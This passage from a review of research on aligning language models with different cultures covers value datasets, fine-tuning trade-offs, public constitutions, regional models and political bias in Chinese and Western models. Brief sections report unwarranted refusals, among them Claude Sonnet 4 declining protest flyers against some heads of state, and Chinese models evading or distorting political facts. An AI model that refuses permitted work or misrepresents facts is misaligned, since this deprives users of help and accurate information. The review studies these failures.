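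Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, turned survey answers into something closer to real conversations. They used a dataset that combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, and selected 100 people from each of 20 countries to match the country's mix of sex, age and education. They kept only questions about how people ought to live or what they ought to value, which excluded questions such as whether elections are fair.

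For each person and each group of related questions, a language model was given the person's background and answers and used them to write a situation, a reply that fitted the answers, and a reply that conflicted with them. A second step expanded the replies to the length of normal chatbot answers. The paper reports roughly 500,000 examples in total, although five examples per person for each of 41 groups of questions would give 410,000 for 2,000 people.

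The survey's respondents never saw the replies that a model wrote on their behalf. A woman in Zimbabwe who told an interviewer that obedience is an important quality in a child might have disliked the reply written for her. The replies still preserved much of the difference between countries. A program could tell which of five countries a person came from 89.4% of the time using the original survey answers and 78.0% of the time using the model's replies, compared with 20% by chance.

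The researchers trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate scoring system. They then tested the versions with a different framework, GLOBE, which uses surveys of middle managers to describe societies on nine dimensions. The models answered 900 open-ended dilemmas, such as whether to give employees equal bonuses or reward the best performers, and GPT-5 Mini scored their replies.

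Training reduced the model's average distance from a country's GLOBE profile by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the untrained model the user's country reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%. The gains from training carried over to a different survey and to open-ended answers, which is a much stronger result than improvement on the training questions alone.

It is less clear how much each version learned about its own country. The five versions remained far more alike than the countries, and kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles. Training on the preferred replies alone kept more, about 30%. If all five countries differ from the original model in similar ways, one general shift could bring every version closer to its target. Agarwal and colleagues could check this by comparing the Indian version with Japan's profile. If it fitted Japan nearly as well as the Japanese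 version did, most of the gain would not be specific to either country.

People from three of the countries also compared the trained models' replies with the original model's. When asked which reply was more typical of their country's values, they chose the trained model's with an estimated probability of 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. The comparison used 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the difference would be harder to notice in ordinary use. In India, people also chose the version trained on PLURAL over one trained on Community Alignment (62%), but in Brazil the two were about equal.

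### Gains for one group and losses for another

Czolgowski and Iyasele tested how correcting a model for the people it represents worst affects everyone else. They asked models to answer one World Values Survey question, "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). The models answered as people from 63 groups in China, Slovakia and the United States. The groups differed in age, sex and education.

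The study uses the Wasserstein distance, which, unlike the Jensen-Shannon distance, takes the order of the options into account. For each number from 1 to 9, it compares the share of people who chose that number or lower with the same share of the model's answers. The distance is the sum of these differences divided by nine, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If everyone in a group answers 1, the distance is 0.11 for a model that always answers 2 and 1 for a model that always answers 10.

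One of the models was Bielik, from Poland. The five groups it represented worst were all American, so the researchers trained it on those groups' most common answers to 236 survey questions unrelated to religion. Its distance from the five groups on the question about God then fell by an average of 16.8%.

But Bielik's average distance from the Chinese groups rose by 50.2%. For Chinese men over 65 with little schooling, the distance more than tripled. The five groups that Bielik represented worst were now all Chinese. Its answers for Slovaks improved by about 10%, probably because Slovaks and Americans have similar average views on the question. These gains and losses largely cancelled out across the groups outside the training data, so the average for those groups showed no significant harm.

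The same method failed with Qwen, a smaller Chinese model. After training on the answers of the five Chinese groups it represented worst, it represented four of them even less well. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that Qwen was too small or that its earlier preference training made it harder to change, but they didn't test either explanation. Both models may have learned to favor high or low numbers rather than learning anything about a culture. Researchers could test this by training a model on the same answers with the groups' labels shuffled.

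The losses matter most if one model serves everyone. A company could attach Bielik's new adapter only for American users and leave its answers to Chinese users unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a separate version for each country. Separate versions avoid these losses, but a company must again guess each user's country.

However, a single adapter can sometimes work well for several countries. In the PlurVA shared task of 2026, teams built systems to answer multiple-choice questions about values in China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (Kotalawala and Jayatilleke, 2026) describes one team's system, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that gave the expected answer 78.5% of the time for China, 71.5% for Indonesia and 91.6% for Sri Lanka. Training one adapter on all three countries made almost no difference to accuracy for China but raised it from 83.4% to 87.3%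 for Sri Lanka. The prompts named the country or its values, which may have helped the model distinguish the three countries.

The Indonesian data allowed another test of majority voting, because five citizens had answered every question. Accuracy was 65.1% when the team trained on the majority's answer and 68.9% when it kept all five answers. Ali and colleagues found the same pattern with toxicity ratings.

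Some of the other improvements had little to do with values. Changing the order of the answer options during training and testing helped with the Indonesian questions, and adjusting how confident the model had to be before answering "yes" raised Sri Lankan accuracy from 89.0% to 91.6%. Before any training, the same model scored 66.2% on Indonesian questions and a competing model 70.3%, apparently on a much smaller set. The gain from training on Indonesian values may therefore have been small. The system was also trained and tested on the same three datasets, so its scores don't show how it would handle an open-ended request for advice.

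### General values and particular situations

Training on survey answers assumes that people's general values predict what they would want in a particular case. Yao and colleagues tested this assumption with the people in Re³Culture, who had also filled in a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten basic values. The researchers used each person's answers to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a specific situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

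This may understate the connection, because a language model translated the values people named into Schwartz's categories, and its mistakes would weaken any pattern. But people's priorities also changed with the topic. On average, they ranked conformity above self-direction in questions about law and rights, but far below it in questions about their own path in life. Someone who rates the two values equally on a questionnaire may therefore have clear and opposite priorities on these two topics.

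A model trained on Indians' general views about obedience could therefore still misjudge what Indians would say about the Hyderabad pharmacist's marriage. This does not necessarily conflict with PLURAL's results. A general questionnaire may predict one person's choice poorly and still help a model move towards a national average, since individual differences partly cancel out.

Re³Culture also found that values differed almost as much between demographic groups within a culture (0.306 on the study's measure) as between cultures (0.354), so it matters which members of a culture are sampled. When language models imitated the participants, the models' answers were generally closer to those of people under 45 than to those of older people. They were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what they personally valued. Models already trained on cultural data still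 matched a community less well than a random sample of its members did.

The dataset includes only situations that participants rated as important, realistic and distinctive of their culture. Participants would have had to leave out even their hardest decisions if people everywhere face similar ones. Training on these situations alone might therefore teach a model to exaggerate cultural differences.

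### Where cultural values and safety conflict

Ali and colleagues conclude that including more people's views makes models safer, so developers don't have to choose between safety and inclusion. The advantage of keeping every rating supports this conclusion, at least when safety means less toxic language. However, training on toxicity alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, while training on toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced it by only 0.159. The combined training also did no better on emotional awareness than training on it alone.

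The results also depended on whose ratings the researchers used. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on the ratings of liberal or white participants scored between 4 and 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on the ratings of conservative or Black participants. However, GPT-4o mini did the scoring. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its scoring may fit some groups' idea of emotional awareness better than others'. If so, a model could score lower because it had learned what Black raters valued.

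The participants came from only two Western countries, and the study doesn't cover cases where a country's majority holds a view that safety training discourages. PLURAL deliberately includes such cases. If a respondent said that bribery can be justified, or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains replies that defend that position. Agarwal and colleagues let developers decide what to do with these replies.

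The models trained by Agarwal and colleagues moved towards the target countries on most GLOBE dimensions but hardly changed on gender equality. The researchers suggest that earlier safety training may have prevented the models from giving less egalitarian answers. This is a failure if the goal is the closest possible match to each country, though a woman applying for a job might welcome it.

Training could also weaken safeguards unrelated to culture, such as refusing to help someone make a weapon. Agarwal and colleagues checked that their models had not lost general knowledge, but a model can keep its knowledge and still become more likely to help with dangerous requests. The PlurVA questions and the question about God can't detect such a change either. Developers could test for it by giving each country's version the same dangerous requests, in its users' languages, before and after training.

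For views about men's and women's rights, it may help to separate describing a value from acting on it. A model could accurately tell a sociologist how many people in a country think men should come first when jobs are scarce, and why, but not apply that view when an employer asks it to choose between applicants. The examples in PLURAL don't teach this distinction, because each one rewards the model for giving advice that agrees with the respondent.

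## AI systems made by regional groups, governments and public panels

In most of the training experiments, researchers chose which values a model should learn. In other projects, public panels, regional organisations and governments have made that choice or had a say in it. Reports on these projects describe who decided and what they built, but few measure whether the finished system reflects the values of the people it serves.

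### A constitution from about 1,000 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. A model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These choices replace some of those that human raters make in ordinary preference training. The list of principles is called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the choices of anonymous raters.

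Anthropic's staff usually choose the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group in San Francisco, asked the public to supply them instead. The 1,002 participants matched the adult population of the United States in age, gender, income and region. All had already read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family.

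The project had five steps:

1. The researchers put 21 example statements online. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on these and on one another's statements, and could add their own after casting 30 votes.
2. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that training could not meet, such as that the AI should report crimes. This left 275 statements.
3. A program sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers kept the statements that did well in both groups.
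4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers.
5. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

To choose statements in the third step, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. Suppose that 86% of all participants agree with each of two statements. If everyone in the larger group (708 people) agrees with the first statement but only 60% of the smaller group (386 people) do, it scores 1 × 0.6 = 0.60. If 86% of each group agrees with the second, it scores 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution. (The two groups add up to 1,094 people, somewhat more than the 1,002 that the paper reports elsewhere.)

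*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' agreement rates partly addresses this, because the smaller group could block a statement that the larger one liked. But it doesn't protect minorities within the groups. If a religious minority made up 2% of the sample, all 20 or so members could reject a statement and barely change its score. Sorting people into more groups would help, but the researchers would then need a lower cut-off, since 86% agreement in each of five groups gives a score of only 0.47.

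About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public's version puts more weight on objectivity, clear answers and the needs of people with disabilities. It also more often describes what the AI should do, while Anthropic's focuses on what the AI should avoid.

| | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a broad knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
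| Correct answers to school mathematics problems | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The ratings work like chess ratings. A gap of 22 points means people comparing the two models' answers would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time, so even the one reliable difference in the table is small.

The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a social bias test, which asks questions with too little information to answer and checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. The difference was comparatively large for disability. The principle about disabled people could have caused this, but the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so they can't trace the difference to a particular principle.

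On a survey of political opinions, the public's model matched Americans' answers slightly less closely than Anthropic's model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for groups from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give a political opinion, in keeping with the principles about impartiality. If so, it scored lower because it did what the public had asked. People may want an AI system to follow their rules without wanting it to share their opinions, and a test of distributional pluralism would then wrongly give that system a lower score.

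The public's model answered some controversial questions. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the scientific consensus, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

The project didn't directly measure whether the model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model follows any particular principle. Vague wording may also partly explain the high level of agreement. Participants voted on general statements without seeing example answers, and they didn't decide what should happen when two principles conflict. Most people would want an AI to be both friendly and honest, but the pharmacist in Hyderabad may need an honest answer that doesn't sound friendly.

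Every participant lived in the United States, so the results don't show what people in other countries value. Huang and colleagues recommend repeating the process with other communities, which they expect could produce different principles.

### OpenAI's panel in 19 countries

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares these rules with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. This panel was more international than Anthropic's, but about a third of its members lived in the United States, and the other 18 countries had an average of about 37 members each. All the panel's members had to be able to read English, which excludes most people in some of the countries.

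OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. Each participant read 5 to 20 of them, ranked four answers to each and explained the ranking, in their own language if they preferred. Three of the answers covered different opinions, much as in the Community Alignment dataset, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

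People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the public largely supports the rules in its Model Spec, but acknowledges that the ranking model had been trained on human preference data. Its rankings might have matched people's nearly as often without the rules. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec.

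The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model used them to propose changes, which OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted, postponed or rejected.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, reproduces one adopted rule change. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content". The new one allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience and makes clear that this applies to any topic, politician or party. Both versions forbid content that exploits the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

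The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers two other subjects that came up in the panel's answers, though other feedback may have contributed to their inclusion. It tells the assistant to respond with care to indirect signs that someone may be suicidal. It also includes an example in which the assistant criticises "conversion therapy" for gay and transgender people on medical grounds, and adds that this does not condemn any religion. In the example, the harm is a question of evidence, so a survey of local opinion would be irrelevant.

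OpenAI did not adopt two changes that many participants wanted. It decided against allowing more political content tailored to particular audiences because it thought the risk of mass political targeting was too great. OpenAI had warned that it was less likely to change its higher-ranking rules, and the rule against helping with targeted political manipulation was among the highest-ranking in the February 2025 edition, according to the blogger Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI also postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had better safeguards.

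The panel in effect advised OpenAI, which made the decisions. A company may have good reasons to overrule a panel. Participants judged each answer separately, without considering, for example, how a rule on erotica might affect children. But OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody checked whether it had understood their views.

The project looked for preferences shared across the whole panel. OpenAI postponed work on cultural disagreements where no single default would satisfy everyone. It suggests that future models could have several defaults, though writing these would require many more people in each country.

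### Systems built for a region or community

Other organisations have built their own systems instead of advising an American company. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, lists Egypt's Horus, Nigeria's N-ATLaS, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, Thailand's OpenThaiGPT, Latin America's Latam-GPT and a Swedish model from AI Sweden. The list comes from a report by Chromatics AI, which argues that companies often adapt a system by translating menus and changing currency symbols without changing its underlying assumptions. Chromatics AI's founder promotes "bespoke culture AI", so the company has an interest in that conclusion. The article gives no test results for any of the six systems.

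A regional system may still depend heavily on foreign ones. Two Indonesian companies, GoTo and Indosat, built an early version of Sahabat-AI from a SEA-LION model. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops the SEA-LION family for Southeast Asian languages and had based that model on Google's Gemma. An answer in Indonesian could therefore reflect choices made in California, Singapore and Jakarta. Further training on Indonesian text may improve a model's Indonesian much more than it changes the model's advice. Sarvam-M's tiny advantage over GPT-4o in the Indian writing experiment is another reason to doubt that local development is enough.

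A system can also fail to reflect the values its makers advertise. The American social media platform Gab says it built its model Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles". The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that in a Washington Post test, half of Arya's answers to political questions contained only left-leaning arguments. Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. Gab serves a political community rather than a region, but the case shows why outsiders need to check a developer's description of a model's values.

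In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days for Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. The broadcaster used the recordings to train a program that turns spoken Māori into text. Te Hiku Media keeps control of the recordings. Its licence draws on *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori idea of guardianship, and requires that uses of the data benefit Māori people.

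A researcher can test such a program by counting the words it gets wrong. This measures its command of the language but reveals almost nothing about values, because the transcript of a grandmother's story expresses her values, not the program's. The community cares more about who may use her voice and for what. Te Hiku Media's approach fits Varshney's requirement that communities be able to use the technology on their own terms, even though its program gives no moral advice.

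A chatbot needs to write a language well and reflect its speakers' values, and a good score for one can hide a poor score for the other. For example, a model could write faultless Indonesian but treat *malu* as a private problem of low confidence, while readers might mark down a model that handles *malu* well because its grammar is clumsy. To separate the two, researchers could ask an editor to polish advice from a model and from local counsellors until both read equally well, and then ask several Indonesians which advice they would give a relative.

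Adapting a system for one place can also affect users elsewhere. Bielik's answers for Chinese people, for example, became less accurate after it was trained on American answers. According to The Tribune, Amazon used specially collected data and reinforcement learning to adapt its assistant Alexa+ for Mexico, and had to make sure that the changes did not make it worse in other languages.

### China's rule and the models made under it

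The Chinese government has gone further than any panel by putting values into law. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public in mainland China to uphold the "core socialist values". The Communist Party officially lists twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship.

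Like the principles in codes of AI ethics, these words can mean different things to different people. The bans in the measures are more specific. They cover content that could undermine national sovereignty, encourage the overthrow of the socialist system or endanger national security, according to the Polish news report *Chińskie vs. zachodnie AI* from Forsal.pl.

Forsal.pl also describes a study in which the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese and five Western models 145 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models more often refused to answer, left out awkward facts or gave short answers. When asked about censorship, they did not mention the "Great Firewall", which blocks foreign websites. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, a Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in custody, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu also tested different languages and neutral topics,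 and concluded that training data alone could not explain the differences.

Results for newer models are more mixed. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports a test in which the evaluation company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. Some Chinese models criticised the government. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers.

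Vals AI scored answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the government in terms a Western liberal democrat would see as favourable, or sided with government authority. Mixed answers scored 0. Readers of the results can choose to count refusals as 0, count them as +1 or exclude them.

That choice can change the result greatly. Suppose a model gives pro-China answers to 30% of the questions, critical answers to 10%, and refuses the other 60%. It scores 0.2 if refusals count as 0, 0.5 if they are excluded, and 0.8 if they count as +1. The choice matters less for most of the recent Chinese models, because they seldom refuse and often endorse official positions instead. DeepSeek's latest model is an exception and still refuses many political questions.

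Other recent tests found less openness. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics and got balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Alibaba's model Qwen avoided the subject of Tiananmen Square. These results are compatible with Vals AI's, since a model's answers can be critical of the government on some questions and repeat the government's views on most others.

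Researchers at the China Media Project also got an earlier model, Qwen3, to describe its guidelines for questions about China's reputation. According to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026), the description called for "positive and constructive" answers about China but neutral ones about other countries. Models can produce false explanations of their own behaviour, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of the answers themselves.

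### Chinese text in American models

A government can also influence models that its laws don't cover. In Vals AI's test, most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China when asked in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger for the Chinese models. Answers were slightly less favourable in traditional Chinese, the script common in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

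Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026) reports the same difference between Chinese and English for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. The likely reason is the text that models learn from. The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China’s Censorship Is Shaping American AI* describes a study of the problem that Molly Roberts and others published in *Nature* in May 2026. State media produce a large share of the Chinese text online, while in English a much larger body of other writing dilutes Beijing's propaganda.

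*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) tested AI models with 36,000 prompts on 60 political issues, in English and Chinese. On China-related issues, especially sovereignty and human rights, the language of the prompt affected a model's bias more than the country where the model was developed. On American government and foreign policy, the country of development predicted its bias better.

Models' answers may also depend on where the models are told they are being used. When Vals AI told models that a company in the United States was using them, their answers generally became less favourable to China. Some became more favourable when it said the company was in mainland China. Someone who writes in Chinese is not necessarily asking for Beijing's view of Taiwan, though a developer might call these shifts cultural adaptation.

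Caution about users' safety can have a similar effect. The Gold Report describes a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III but refused to write them against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. Nicolas Suzor, who led the study, thinks the refusals come partly from a safeguard for people in countries where criticising the head of state can lead to prison. That concern is sensible for a user in Bangkok but is a poor reason to refuse a user in Chicago. Anthropic says its newer models make fewer unwarranted refusals.

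### Whether a state speaks for a culture

The best argument for letting a government choose an AI system's values is that someone has to choose them, and a law is at least public. Voters can also replace an elected government that chooses badly. An official position may be popular too, so a model that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan could reflect the views of most people in mainland China.

But where people can't safely disagree in public, their silence and the text they publish don't show what they think. Chinese culture also extends well beyond the Chinese state. Families in Taipei, Singapore and Chengdu may celebrate Lunar New Year in similar ways and hold similar views about caring for parents, but disagree completely about the Communist Party.

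The state can also oppose customs that many of its citizens follow. The Chinese government campaigns against high bride prices, which a groom's family pays to the bride's, but many rural families still expect them. If a young man asks how much his parents should offer, a model that follows government policy would discourage a large payment, while one that follows his village's customs might suggest an amount. His fiancée might object to the whole custom. Questions like this would distinguish agreement with the state from knowledge of a culture much better than questions about Taiwan do.

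Vals AI asked about politics, so its scores don't measure how well a model reflects Chinese culture. Criticism of China in a model's answers isn't evidence that it reflects the culture either, because a model can learn such criticism from American newspapers. In Luther and Brown's study, DeepSeek's models remained far from measured Chinese values even when told to answer as a Chinese person. A model can therefore follow the Chinese government's position on sovereignty and still poorly reflect what people in China want from work or family life.

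### Developers' own rules

Most people use AI systems whose values a company chose, so the company's published rules matter more in practice than any panel's. The latest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 18 August 2026. The changes listed in the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, not cultural differences.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that models often have to answer questions on which "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that OpenAI doesn't think more intelligence would solve this. OpenAI therefore sets a few fixed limits and a larger number of defaults that people can change. Objectivity is one of the defaults. Users have to ask explicitly for a one-sided answer, so that the model doesn't drift towards a view without them noticing.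 Under the Model Spec, models should also "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum".

By these rules, the pharmacist should get a balanced answer unless she asks for a particular perspective. This comes close to Overton pluralism by default and steerable pluralism on request. But OpenAI's rules rank its own instructions first, then those of the developer whose product uses the model, then the user's. If a matchmaking service told the model to encourage users to seek their parents' approval, that instruction would outrank the pharmacist's wishes, within OpenAI's limits. A religious or regional group could use the same power to give its members a system that fits their values, but members who disagreed with the group would have less say.

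OpenAI says it does not want its models to decide for themselves which instructions are good for society, because the company would then be judging morality on a very broad scale. The company already makes some of those judgements when it chooses the limits and defaults, since many people never change a default.

Anthropic has largely replaced the list of principles it used in 2023 with a constitution published in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to act, where it can, in ways that people with very different worldviews could reasonably accept, and to be wary of making the world more uniform. On contested political questions, Claude should normally give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself. Asking what people could reasonably accept resembles Gabriel's search for fair principles and has the same difficulty. The pharmacist's father and her fiancé may each think the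 other's position is unreasonable, and Claude would have to judge which objections count.

Published rules describe what a company intends, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec. In the Washington Post's test, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 93%. Some of the questions may have had a better-supported answer, so giving only one side would not always be a fault. The questions also concerned American politics, and a model that is even-handed about US taxes may not be so about marriage in India. Testers could find out by putting the pharmacist's question to each model in English, Hindi and Telugu, and asking people on both sides of her family's quarrel whether the answer represents them fairly.
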